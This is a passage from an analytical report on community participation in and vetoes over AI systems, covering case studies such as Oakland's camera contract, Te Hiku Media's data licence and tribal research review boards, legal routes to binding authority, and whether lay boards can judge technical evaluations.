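Local News Matters reports that the full council approved the plan 7–1 on 16 December, after hearing from 145 members of the public. Supporters included shop owners worried about robberies, who were also affected people. The council added safeguards against sharing data outside the state and planned five independent audits over two years. So, as in Amsterdam, the opponents may have had some influence without changing the main decision.

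By late August 2026 the city still hadn't signed the contract, according to the Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), an interview with a local blogger who had checked with the police. The blogger didn't know why, and guessed that the existing cameras were running under an agreement with the state's highway patrol. The council had authorised officials to sign but hadn't required them to. The new cameras that the police had called necessary had not arrived, although no public body had voted to stop them.

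The commission has also supported the existing cameras. Draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) record a 5–0 vote in June to endorse the police's annual report on licence-plate readers, with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October vote, which was about a larger network, but it suggests that a body of residents won't automatically refuse police technology. A month later, the agenda listed allegations that two intelligence networks had accessed Flock data in violation of state law.

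Nearby Mountain View did cancel its contract with Flock. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that the city's police found Flock had switched on a setting that let federal agencies search the city's data. Another setting, active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras, had let other California agencies run about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut off every camera on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later.

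Mountain View could stop using the cameras without a special commission because it was the customer. But that power was of little help while the city didn't know how the vendor had set them up. The tribal clinic would be in a similar position if the developer changed the model behind the chatbot without telling anyone.

### Control over languages

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls the data that goes into a model. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori. It has refused to give the recordings to outside companies, and it shares its work under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, under which it is a guardian of the data rather than an owner. Users need its permission, and their projects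 must benefit Māori people.

Te Hiku's power has an ordinary legal basis. It holds the recordings, and a licence sets terms for anyone who wants them. Within that limit, its power is considerable. Because Te Hiku develops the software itself, it can choose what the software is for, test it with speakers and refuse a partner without asking another developer.

But Te Hiku controls only its own data. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), written by Te Hiku staff, objected that the training data included more than 1,300 hours of Māori, over four times what Te Hiku's own campaign had collected. Te Hiku had not given permission for such a model, and its licence gave it no way to prevent the release. A community with the only good recordings of its language would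 have more power, at least until someone else put others online.

The Cherokee Nation has instead used its authority as a government. Its principal chief signed an AI policy on 21 August 2025 that covers all of the nation's departments and operations, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*. The nation's *Data Sovereignty and Governance Task Force* page (2025) also lists recommendations on AI, data and cybersecurity from a task force working under an executive order.

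The Cherokee Nation's AI policy lets staff use AI to summarise public information, draft messages, write code and think up ideas, provided they check the quality of its output. Reports disagree about who decides on uses of the Cherokee language. Tribal Business News' *Cherokee Nation enacts AI policy to balance innovation with cultural protection* says that fluent speakers must "provide input", while Norman (2025), in *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*, says that they must review and approve any such use. If their approval is required, speakers have binding authority over a type of AI output, based on a skill that few outside testers have, but if they only provide input, a department can still publish a bad translation over their objections.

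The Cherokee Nation's AI policy governs the Nation's own conduct. It can tell a Cherokee department which tools to use, but unlike some nations' research codes, it doesn't by itself regulate private companies on the reservation. It also can't regulate the Amazon sellers who, according to Cox (2025) in *AI in a Tribal Context*, have offered AI-generated books in Native languages with invented translations. Cox also reports that as of November 2025, no Native nation was believed to have passed a law regulating AI.

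Native nations are already AI customers. Cox lists a Cherokee legal assistant built with a Microsoft product and a tribal health centre in Nevada that uses AI to write up medical charts. The invented clinic is therefore plausible, and its nation could already adopt a rule like the Cherokee one. For example, it could require a pharmacist to approve any use of AI that gives advice on doses, as fluent speakers may have to approve translations under the Cherokee rule.

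### Trials closer to evaluation

Two other projects involve affected people in judging a particular system, which is closer to the full proposal. Nesta, a British research foundation, tried out a safety label for AI tools in humanitarian work. The label combines a technical review, a check on the organisation that will use the tool, and the views of the affected community.

Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes a test in November 2024 in Antakya, a Turkish city that earthquakes had devastated the year before. It concerned a Red Cross tool that uses satellite images to find damaged buildings. In two workshops, 24 residents watched short animations about how the tool worked and how it could fail, questioned experts, discussed the risks and voted. One risk was that the tool would underestimate the damage in some places, and people there would get less than their share of aid.

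About 22 of the 24 residents (92 per cent) were positive about using the tool. They ranked the safety measures they wanted, with staff training and continued monitoring at the top. Some pointed out that human inspection had faults too, since local people who inspect buildings after an earthquake may be traumatised themselves. Nesta put the residents' views and a recommendation on a prototype label, next to the results of the technical tests.

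This is useful evidence that people without technical training can discuss a specific AI tool and set conditions on it. It is weaker evidence that they would approve of such tools in general, because Nesta chose what the animations explained, the group was small, and people may approve more readily when their vote has no consequences. The Red Cross did the technical evaluation of its own tool, so the residents decided which risks were acceptable using the Red Cross's measurements. They helped interpret the results but could not check them independently.

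They also had no power to stop the tool. Humanitarian workers told Nesta that community accountability was important, but they couldn't see their organisations signing up for the label unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies tried it first. A major donor might be able to make the voluntary label close to compulsory by refusing to pay for any tool without it.

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, gives communities a different power, that of helping to run an audit. In the method described in its *Community-led AI Audits*, community members first choose which system to investigate, perhaps one that rejects their loan applications or screens their CVs. Auditors then interview people about their experiences and study the system and the law. Next, community members help collect evidence. They may donate records of their dealings with the system or take part in an experiment,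 for instance by submitting applications that differ in only one detail. Finally, auditors and community members analyse the results and decide what to do with them.

The method works best where a developer won't cooperate, because people can test a system from outside without permission. They can choose what to test, have some control over the test and are free to publish the results. But they see only the system's inputs and outputs. If an experiment finds that a lender rejects more applicants from one district, the lender may reply that those applicants had lower incomes, which the auditors will find hard to check without the lender's data.

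This kind of audit also doesn't require anyone to change anything. Eticas lists campaigns, advice to lawmakers and lawsuits as the ways to act on the findings, so any change depends on a regulator, a court or an embarrassed company. Patients of the tribal clinic could use such an audit to give the council evidence not selected by the developer, and the council could then act on it as the customer.

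### What each legal route can stop

The routes to binding authority differ in whom they bind.

| Route | Example | Can it stop a deployer? | Can it stop a developer's general release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign law | A Native nation's research code or AI policy | Yes, within the nation's own government, and on its land if it passes a law that says so | No, though it could regulate what the developer does on its land |
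| Statute | German works councils, Oakland's ordinance | Yes, for the uses the statute covers | Not in these examples |
| Procurement conditions | Mountain View's decision to drop its cameras | Yes, if the deployer's own leaders decide to | Only by making the developer fear lost sales |
| Data licence | Te Hiku Media | Yes, if the deployer needs the licensed data or software | No, if the developer can train on other data |
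| Contract | A clinic's purchase agreement | Yes, on the terms both sides accepted | Only if the developer agrees to that term |

A contract could in theory give affected people the most power. A developer could promise not to release a model until a community board had approved it, and the board could sue if the developer broke that promise. None of the communities described here has such a contract.

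A large customer has more influence over a developer than a small clinic does. In July 2025 a presidential order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't ban any model from the market, but it gives developers that want government business a reason to adjust their models. The government chose these standards, not the people affected by the models it buys. But a group of tribal health systems could do the same by agreeing on a shared set of tests and refusing to buy any model that failed them. Together they would put more pressure on a developer than any single clinic could, although the developer could still release the model to everyone else.

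European law on AI mostly gives affected people a chance to be heard. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies and some private ones must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, what might go wrong and what they will do if it does, and notify a national authority. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but gives them no veto. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

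The same Act does give the European Commission a power over general release. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Members of the public can complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the Act, but they can't make the Commission use this power.

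American federal policy is weaker. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum practices for agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. These include testing beforehand, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal. Agencies should also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. As in Amsterdam, an agency may hear objections and go ahead anyway. The memorandum applies to the government's own use of AI, so it would not cover a clinic run by a Native nation or the developer's decision to release a model.

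In October 2026 The Next Web reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. Like the thresholds in Anthropic's own policy, this test would not cover a chatbot that occasionally gets a dose wrong. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. Safety advocates preferred a stronger bill already before Congress.

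## Which communities could claim a veto, and on what grounds?

The law gives a few communities a binding say over AI but leaves open who else should have one. A Native nation, a chatbot's disabled users and drivers who get their work through an app could all ask for a veto, the power to stop a model's use or release, but they would need different arguments. The nation can appeal to self-government, its right to decide what happens in its own jurisdiction. Disabled users can appeal to affectedness, the idea that people who bear a decision's effects should share in making it. The drivers might add that a company free to ignore them has arbitrary power over their working lives. No community is known to have vetoed a general-purpose model's release, so these arguments come mainly from political philosophy, and the closest real dispute comes from genetic research.

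### A nation's right to govern itself

A nation that bases its veto on self-government doesn't have to show that a model would harm anyone. Its council could refuse a clinic's chatbot because it distrusts the developer or would rather pay for a nurse. Kabata reports that the Havasupai put a moratorium on biomedical research in their territory after their dispute with Arizona State University. They did not have to prove that each future study would be dangerous.

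This authority covers a nation's citizens, anyone who lives on its reservation and outsiders who work there, according to *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, an article about cancer research and outreach in Arizona. Disabled users and people who drive for an app have no territory, government or agreed list of members, so they need some other argument for a veto. A disability organisation can speak for its members, but it can't make rules for disabled people who never joined.

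International standards treat the two kinds of group differently. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments should consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them or approving projects on their land. Consent is free if given without pressure, prior if given before the work begins, and informed if the people had the relevant facts. If the Havasupai's account is right, their council's consent to the diabetes study was prior but not informed. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people's organisations, but doesn't require those organisations' agreement.

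Governments dispute how much power the consent standard gives. When the United States announced its support for the declaration in 2010, it said it understood the consent provisions to call for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. The declaration is also not a binding treaty, and it addresses governments rather than companies. A council could still use it as a checklist when buying a chatbot, for instance by insisting on seeing the test results before signing.

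### Citizens who live off tribal land

Self-government is hardest to apply to citizens who live off tribal land. About 71% of tribal citizens do, according to Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*. Federal policies that moved Native people into cities are part of the reason. The workshop met online three times in March and April 2021, and 36 people attended at least one session. They discussed who should approve genetic research when a Native person gives a sample in a city, outside any tribe's jurisdiction.

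Nobody has settled which communities could claim a veto. Beans and colleagues noted in a 2019 review that a city's Native residents may belong to several tribes with different political systems, so it can be hard to tell which government has the right to review a study. According to the plan for one smoking study, *Identifying pragmatic solutions to reduce cigarette smoking prevalence in Indigenous North Americans*, no specific review board process exists for Native people in cities. Its researchers promise to seek feedback from the community instead, which is advisory participation.

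The workshop's attendees wanted tribes to have a role wherever their citizens live. They appealed to solidarity (a tribe's duty to care for its members) and wanted group protections to include Indigenous peoples whom the federal government does not recognise. They also wanted to prevent the use of a few members' samples from harming the whole group.

One attendee compared collecting samples off the reservation to going to another country and taking its data. The comparison is imperfect because a French citizen living in Chicago can join an American study without asking France. Another attendee suggested that a tribal council announce its position on a study and let members in the city decide for themselves. Others proposed agreements under which urban Native organisations would oversee the research. The attendees had all worked with Native communities on subjects such as genetics, law or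 public policy, so their views are informed, but they don't show how most Native people in cities would feel if a distant council refused a study they wanted to join.

A similar gap could arise for AI, though this is an inference. Suppose a citizen of the clinic's nation moves to Phoenix, where her new hospital uses the same model. The council has no authority over the hospital. It also has less reason to intervene than it would in a genetic study because, unlike her DNA, her question about a headache usually reveals nothing about her relatives.

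### The people a decision affects

The woman in Phoenix could instead appeal to what political theorists call the all-affected interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. People can invoke it without having a government or a territory. It covers the hospital's patients, disabled people whose job applications a model rejects, and the grandmother whose grandson sorts her pills on a chatbot's advice.

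It is hard to know where to stop adding communities that could claim a veto. Theorists call the question of who belongs to a democratic decision-making group the boundary problem. The group can't settle it by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would include many more people than supporters of the principle usually have in mind. Suppose the council is deciding whether to keep the chatbot in its own clinic or share it with the next town. The people of that town are affected only if the council decides to share, so we would have to know the result of the vote before we could say who was entitled to vote, and their votes might change the result. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision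 could affect. Since almost any proposal might come up, nearly everyone in the world would have a vote on almost everything.

A general-purpose model comes close to this in practice, because nearly anyone might use it or deal with someone who does. But a commentary in Tech Policy Press warns that large public forums risk diluting the concerns of the people a system affects most. It describes forums that Meta and Stanford University held with thousands of people around the world, on questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

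A narrower rule would count only the people whom a decision coerces. Amsterdam's welfare applicants would qualify, because they couldn't opt out of Smart Check. Someone who chooses to ask a chatbot for a recipe would not, and neither would the grandmother, although the chatbot could put her in hospital. Another rule could give people with more at stake a larger say, but whoever measured the stakes would have considerable power over the result.

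Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither affectedness nor coercion satisfactory as a test of who should decide. He argues that we should settle three questions together: who decides, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues are on the agenda. For example, a panel of patients might have power only over dosing advice at their own clinic. Deciding who belongs on that panel is much easier than deciding who should vote on a model's worldwide release.

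The argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them supports, at most, a share in the decision rather than a veto. If a decision affects a million people equally, each has a claim to a millionth of the say. A minority needs a further reason to block everyone else, for example that its members would suffer the worst harm and would always be outvoted. Disabled job applicants could plausibly make both claims about a hiring tool.

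### Freedom from arbitrary power

People may also want a veto because they don't want to depend on someone else's goodwill. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if whoever holds that power is kind. A developer that follows all of its patients' advice has this kind of power if it could stop at any time. Amsterdam had similar power over its Participation Council because the city could choose which of the council's advice to take.

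This argument is strongest for people who can't easily leave. A driver who earns most of her income through one app has to accept how it assigns work. The argument is much weaker for a well-paid programmer who uses a chatbot for hours a day but could switch to a rival in a minute.

Protection from arbitrary power does not necessarily require a veto, though. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public needs ways to challenge decisions collectively, which require the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. Drivers with a union, access to a court and an outside audit might have all three and still be unable to block anything in advance. A veto can work before the harm happens, unlike the Dutch court ruling against SyRI.

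A veto can be arbitrary too. If a board may refuse a model without giving reasons, everyone who wanted the model depends on the board's goodwill instead of the developer's. Anyone who defends a veto as protection against arbitrary power should therefore require the board to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

| Possible claimant | Self-government | Affectedness | Protection from arbitrary power |
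|---|---|---|---|
| A Native nation's council | Strong within its jurisdiction | Strong, on behalf of its citizens | Strong if the nation has few other suppliers |
| The nation's citizens in a distant city | Disputed | Strong if a local service uses the model on them | Depends on whether they can choose another service |
| Disabled people | None without further argument | Strong where the harm falls mainly on them | Strong if an employer or public agency uses the model to judge them |
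| Drivers who work through an app | None without further argument | Strong for decisions about pay and work | Strong if one app provides most of their income |
| Occasional users of a chatbot | None | Usually weak | Weak, because they can switch |

### The case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to the demand for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. The demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer any real need for legitimacy. Participation duplicates existing institutions. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. It is morally short-sighted, so it creates oversights and problems of its own. Finally, it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

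The objection about resources applies directly to community boards. A nation of 650 people can't spare many of them to study models, while a large developer can hire a team to deal with the board. If the work is unpaid, the members will tend to be people with free evenings, who may not be those most at risk. The objection about the wrong response also partly applies to the clinic. If patients rely on a chatbot because there are too few nurses, a vote on the chatbot won't fix the shortage.

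Himmelreich wants democratic control of AI, but would get it by making public administration more democratic. A related view is that elected governments already represent everyone a model affects. On this view, legislators can hear from patients who fear a chatbot and patients who need it, weigh their interests, and lose the next election if they get the balance wrong. A board that answers to one community has no duty to weigh the interests of anyone else.

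A Native nation can accept most of this argument. Its council is a government, usually an elected one, so leaving decisions to elected governments supports the council's authority over the clinic.

Other groups have to show that elected governments are failing them. Disabled people can cite New York's law on hiring tools, which left out disability. Māori speakers can point out that they had no vote in the country where OpenAI built Whisper. The objection that a veto would duplicate existing institutions also depends on whether those institutions do the job. The US federal testing centre focuses on national security, which leaves out how a clinic's chatbot handles questions about insulin.

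The legitimacy objection is stronger against some vetoes than others. A company that offers a chatbot to willing customers may need no more public permission than a publisher does. A welfare office that uses a model to pick people for investigation exercises public authority over them and needs to justify doing so.

*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues, in reply to Himmelreich and others, that relying on external democratic control means underestimating how much AI influences democracy itself. If chatbots shape what voters believe, voters are not entirely independent judges of chatbots. This is as much a problem for a community board as for a parliament, because board members use chatbots too. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation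 may have drawbacks. Even if these replies to the sceptics succeed, a group that wants a veto still has to show why it should have one.

### People who would lose a useful model

Suppose a blind man in Ohio uses a model to read his mail, and a community elsewhere blocks the next version for everyone because it handles that community's dialect badly. He could object that he didn't elect the community's board and can't vote it out. He is denied the new version of a tool he needs every day, to protect people who could have chosen not to use it. He is also affected by the decision, which gives him a claim on the same grounds as the community.

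*Democratising AI* (2023) describes a related conflict, in which respecting the public's wish to restrict access to certain AI systems may make it harder for other people to develop AI. In the blog post *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a kind of democracy that searches for a community's true values and then pushes minorities to go along with them. The criticism is broader than vetoes, but it would apply to a board that blocked a model everywhere because of its own community's beliefs.

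The community can reply that declining to use a model often doesn't protect anyone. A job applicant can't decline an employer's screening tool, and the grandmother never chose the chatbot. It can add that the man in Ohio might lose very little if the developer could fix the fault in a month. These replies are good when the harm is serious and nobody can prevent it locally. They don't help much in the dialect case, because the community could keep the model out of its own schools and clinics without affecting the man in Ohio.

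### One model for every community

Harini Suresh and colleagues, in *Participation in the age of foundation models*, doubt that communities can have much control over a general-purpose model itself. They describe a "participatory ceiling", an inherent limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant to work almost everywhere. One reason is that companies have little incentive to share control. But a university or government that built such a model would also face this limit, because participation relies on local knowledge and the model has to suit every locality at once.

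One of Suresh and colleagues' examples is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model. The company kept principles that most people agreed on and dropped the more controversial ones. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could give an opinion, but she could contribute much more if asked about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom.

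Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers of decisions on top of the general model. The middle layer serves a whole field, such as health care, where patient groups and professionals share data, tests and rules. The top layer covers a particular service in a particular place. Their medical example is hypothetical but draws on real uses of AI and a discussion with an expert in the field. In it, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, then use them to improve and audit software that transcribes appointments. Each hospital's community consults the audits and decides whether it wants the software. A small clinic could refuse a model without testing everything itself.

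The middle layer could also pressure developers. Suresh and colleagues suggest that news organisations could assert their copyright claims together, because a single writer has too little leverage to change how developers collect data. Communities with recordings of the same language could try something similar.

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, are more hopeful about participation in commercial AI. They identify three tensions: companies develop AI centrally, while community work is spread out; companies deal with publics they can calculate, while communities define themselves; and companies tend to value public input for what it produces, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake. They think these tensions depend on circumstances and could be resolved. They argue that commercial AI needed large investments to reach its present scale,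 and that participation could also grow with investment.

Meg Young worked on both papers, and their conclusions are compatible. More money could pay for interpreters, shared tests and board members' time, but it would not make 50 communities want the same model. Their differences matter a great deal if each can stop a release.

### How vetoes add up

Suppose 20 boards each refuse 5% of the models they review, and each decides independently. A model can be released only if all 20 accept it, and the chance of that is

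$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 50 boards the chance is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If every board independently accepts 19 models out of 20, about 36% of models would pass 20 boards and about 8% would pass 50. If each of the 574 federally recognised tribes had a veto and refused only one model in 1,000, together they would still block about 44% of models.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because boards would often object to the same faults. Suppose 4% of models are so bad that every board refuses them, and each board refuses another 1% of the rest for reasons of its own. Each board still refuses about 5% overall, but about 79% of models would pass all the boards if there were 20, and 58% if there were 50. Developers could also repair a model and submit it again.

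Another option is to block a model only if at least three of the 20 boards refuse it. If each board independently refuses 5% of models, about 92% of models would then pass. But if a fault harms only the speakers of one language, only one board might object, and that board could no longer stop the model, so small communities would lose the protection they wanted a veto for.

### Vetoes over a community's own affairs

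If each board's decision applies only to its own community, one board's refusal doesn't reduce the models available to the others. Each of the 20 communities would have the 95% of models that it accepts. If any board could veto a model for all 20, each community would have only 36%. Out of every 100 models, it would refuse five and lose another 59 that it had accepted but other boards had vetoed.

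A community can limit its veto by territory, as Oakland did when it banned its staff from using predictive policing software, or by service, as the council would by refusing the chatbot at its clinic. Neither kind of veto would stop people from using the same model on their phones. A veto over data, like Te Hiku Media's licence, applies wherever the data goes, but a developer may be able to find other recordings.

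A veto over a language is harder to classify because it restricts only a small part of what the model does, but does so worldwide. If Māori speakers could make a developer switch off Māori transcription, English speakers would lose nothing, but a Māori speaker in London who relied on the feature would lose it too. The Cherokee rule on translation avoids this problem because it covers only the nation's own departments.

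A community cannot protect itself from some harms by refusing to use a model locally. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, keeping it out of a local clinic would protect nobody. This is a good reason for somebody to have power over the model's general release. But because the danger threatens everyone, it is a better reason to give that power to a government, or several governments acting together, than to a single community.

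None of the three grounds gives one community a convincing claim to block a general-purpose model for everyone. A nation's jurisdiction doesn't extend that far. Being affected by the model gives everyone else a claim too, and an unchecked general veto would replace one arbitrary power with another. The case for a limited veto is much stronger, particularly for a nation, or for people who can't avoid a system that an employer or public agency uses on them.

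### Disagreement within and between communities

Even a limited veto requires someone to decide for the community. When the Ojibwe band's review board and its main governing body disagreed over the Duluth lakes study, the governing body could settle the matter. Disabled people disagree too, as the raters in *DisaBench* did, but they have no equivalent body. They could form a panel, but interested parties might try to influence who sits on it.

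A minority within the community may want what the majority refuses. Suppose the council rejects the chatbot for religious reasons, but a teenager wants to ask it about contraception because the clinic's nurse knows her mother. Attendees at the genetics workshop did not think that individual rights override collective harms, and many would object to describing this as a conflict between group and individual. But their argument relied partly on the fact that one person's sample can expose others, and the teenager's question exposes nobody else. The council could keep the chatbot out of its clinic, explain why, and still leave her free to use one on her phone.

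Communities can also want opposite things from one model. Suppose blind users want it to tell them who is in the room, while women hiding from violent former partners want it never to identify a stranger. Limited vetoes don't help, because both groups use the same rooms and the decision affects both. Since neither group governs the other, a legislature or regulator that answers to both would be better placed to decide. This is close to the arrangement Himmelreich prefers.

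Conflicts between Native nations may be harder to resolve, since each has a right to govern itself. Beans, Blanchard and colleagues report that genetic findings about one group can support inferences about others with a shared history, so one nation's consent can expose another that refused. A shared language could cause a similar conflict. One council might license its recordings for a translation tool that its schools need, while a neighbouring council wants to keep the language from outsiders. Each controls its own recordings, but the finished tool would work on both nations' speech. If they agreed to license recordings only jointly, either council could keep the tool out of the other's schools.

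## Could a community board judge technical evidence about a model?

A community board will have to read test results, and most of its members will not be engineers or statisticians. How much this matters depends on which judgements the board has to make, because an evaluation combines several that call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Judgement | Example at the clinic | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
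| Which harms matter | Whether revealing a diagnosis is worse than missing a symptom | Experience of life in the community |
| Whether the test captures them | Whether the test questions resemble the ones patients ask | Experience of being a patient there, and skill in designing tests |
| Whether the statistics are sound | Whether 100 questions are enough | Statistics |
| Whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon | Whether its attack code would get into the clinic's network | Specialist training, and sometimes secret information |
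| How much risk is acceptable | Whether one wrong dose in 1,000 is tolerable | The facts about the risk and the alternatives, though these don't settle the answer |

Suppose the developer reports that the chatbot answered 100 questions about doses without a mistake. If the chatbot actually got 3% of such questions wrong, its chance of passing would be

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

A model that answers all 100 test questions correctly could still have an error rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If patients ask it 5,000 dosing questions a year, that could mean nearly 150 wrong answers. A statistician would see this at once, but living with diabetes for twenty years would not help a patient notice it.

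The calculation also assumes that the 100 questions are a fair sample of what patients ask, and the patient may know more about that than the statistician. The patient might point out that people at this clinic often split pills to make a prescription last, and that none of the questions is about pill splitting.

Lived experience is therefore a kind of expertise, but a narrow one. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* recommends involving the people with the most relevant experience, who may be patients, carers or health professionals, and warns that patients can't stand in for the public. A man who injects insulin knows a lot about using it at home but may know nothing about how the chatbot treats deaf patients.

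A board member may also have both kinds of knowledge. *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science* defines professional scientists by the institutions they work in, which leaves open whether a lay person can be an expert. A retired pharmacist on the clinic's board would be a lay member who knows more about dosing than most of the developer's engineers.

Board members' experience helps least with evidence about weapons and cyberattacks. It takes a microbiologist to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. How much of this danger to accept is still a value judgement, but no single community should make it alone.

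### Lippmann and Dewey on what citizens can judge

The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey disagreed in the 1920s about how far citizens can judge matters that experts understand better. Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public* that modern life had become too complicated for people to have an informed opinion on every public question, and admitted that he couldn't find the time to do so himself. He had also written propaganda in the First World War, and thought the public was easy to manipulate. He wanted experts to run things, while the public used votes, strikes and boycotts to support or oppose them and hold them to the rules.

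Dewey agreed that investigation was a job for experts, but he thought that experts who never heard from ordinary people would end up governing for the benefit of a few. In his view, citizens needed to be able to judge "the bearing of the knowledge supplied by others upon common concerns", even if they lacked the skill to investigate. He compared them to a person wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it.

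Neither Lippmann nor Dewey expected citizens to check the statistics. In Lippmann's view, the clinic's board could ask whether an independent tester had run the dosing test and whether the developer had interfered, but would leave the results to the tester. In Dewey's, an expert would explain that the error rate might be as high as 3%, and the board would decide what that meant for the clinic's patients.

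Lippmann's point about time applies less to a standing board than to a whole electorate, because a board can spend months learning about one chatbot. His worry about manipulation is harder to answer. If the only person explaining the results works for the developer, the board may base its decision on a misleading account.

### Stages where the public can improve a test

*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues for public involvement on the grounds that it can produce better science. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) lists the five areas where Matias and Price think the public can help.

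Equipoise here means that people who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared test and to accepting its outcome. For example, a council and a developer might agree on a pass mark before anyone runs a chatbot. Public involvement can also improve measurement. If researchers use the cost of care to measure patients' health, a fall in costs may look like success when patients have only stopped going to the doctor. Patients and nurses could point this out.

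The other areas are explanation (working out why a system produces its outputs), inference and interpretation. As an example of inference, Matias and Price cite a project by HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in Pennsylvania's child welfare system. The project found that the tool unfairly labelled certain families "high risk".

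Of the five, only equipoise comes close to an argument for binding authority. A developer can take advice on measurement and still ignore the result, but a promise to accept the outcome means little if it binds only the community. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) observes that participation in AI typically starts after someone else has defined the problem and the criteria for success. That is too late for equipoise, and probably for much of the help with measurement.

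In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price gives the detailed example of complaints against Chicago police officers. The police had long published summaries of these complaints, but not the complaints themselves. In 2020 a judge ordered the city to release the text, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation. Hundreds of volunteers read and categorised complaints, and researchers used their labels to train a model that categorised the rest. The volunteers found incidents of sexual assault or rape that the police had recorded as more routine misconduct, such as an improper search. They also noticed many complaints that the police hadn't acted on missing-person reports, and this finding led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

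This is good evidence that people without technical training can correct an official measurement, but weaker evidence about testing AI, because the volunteers checked police records rather than a model's answers. Nobody gave the same complaints to paid experts for comparison, and Price's account doesn't establish how many volunteers had been through anything similar. Price is also describing her own organisation's work.

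### Staff, consultants and training

Tribal boards have found several ways to get technical help. Southcentral Foundation created a research department in 2006, a year after adopting its research policy. Hiratsuka and colleagues report that the department has 25 staff, 76% of whom are Alaska Native or American Indian. Those with doctorates trained in fields such as psychology, pharmaceutics and public health. Staff check the science of each submission first, so the board of directors itself doesn't have to find the faults in a data analysis plan. The staff also do their own research and work with university teams, which presumably keeps their skills current.

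The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board sends a study to an outside consultant only when it needs expert advice, and the vote stays with the board.

IHC, a health clinic in southern California that serves nine tribes, has built up expertise within the institutional review board (IRB) it set up in 2004. Deborah Morton, an epidemiologist and anthropologist, chairs the board, which also includes the clinic's chief medical officer, other clinic staff and members of the nine tribes. In *Creating research capacity through a tribally based institutional review board* (Morton, Proudfit and colleagues, 2013), board members describe learning about research from academics and teaching them about their culture. Morton said in an earlier talk, *Creating Capacity Through A Tribally-Based IRB* (2010), that the clinic can keep using the research tools that projects leave behind. An AI board could likewise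 keep its test questions and scoring software for the next model.

IHC counts more than 20 publications from its one clinic. This suggests that the board hasn't stopped research, but it doesn't show how well members judge it. The board's chair is also a main source for claims of its success. IHC asks that published results contain "nothing negative" that could harm its patients. Like the Ojibwe band's rule, this could block publication of a true finding.

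Smaller nations may struggle to copy any of this. The University of Arizona's *How to Build and Sustain a Tribal IRB* (2019) says that most tribal review committees are unpaid volunteers. Federal rules require a board to have at least five members, including one with scientific training and one without. The guide suggests having a doctor present for medical studies and calling in other experts when necessary.

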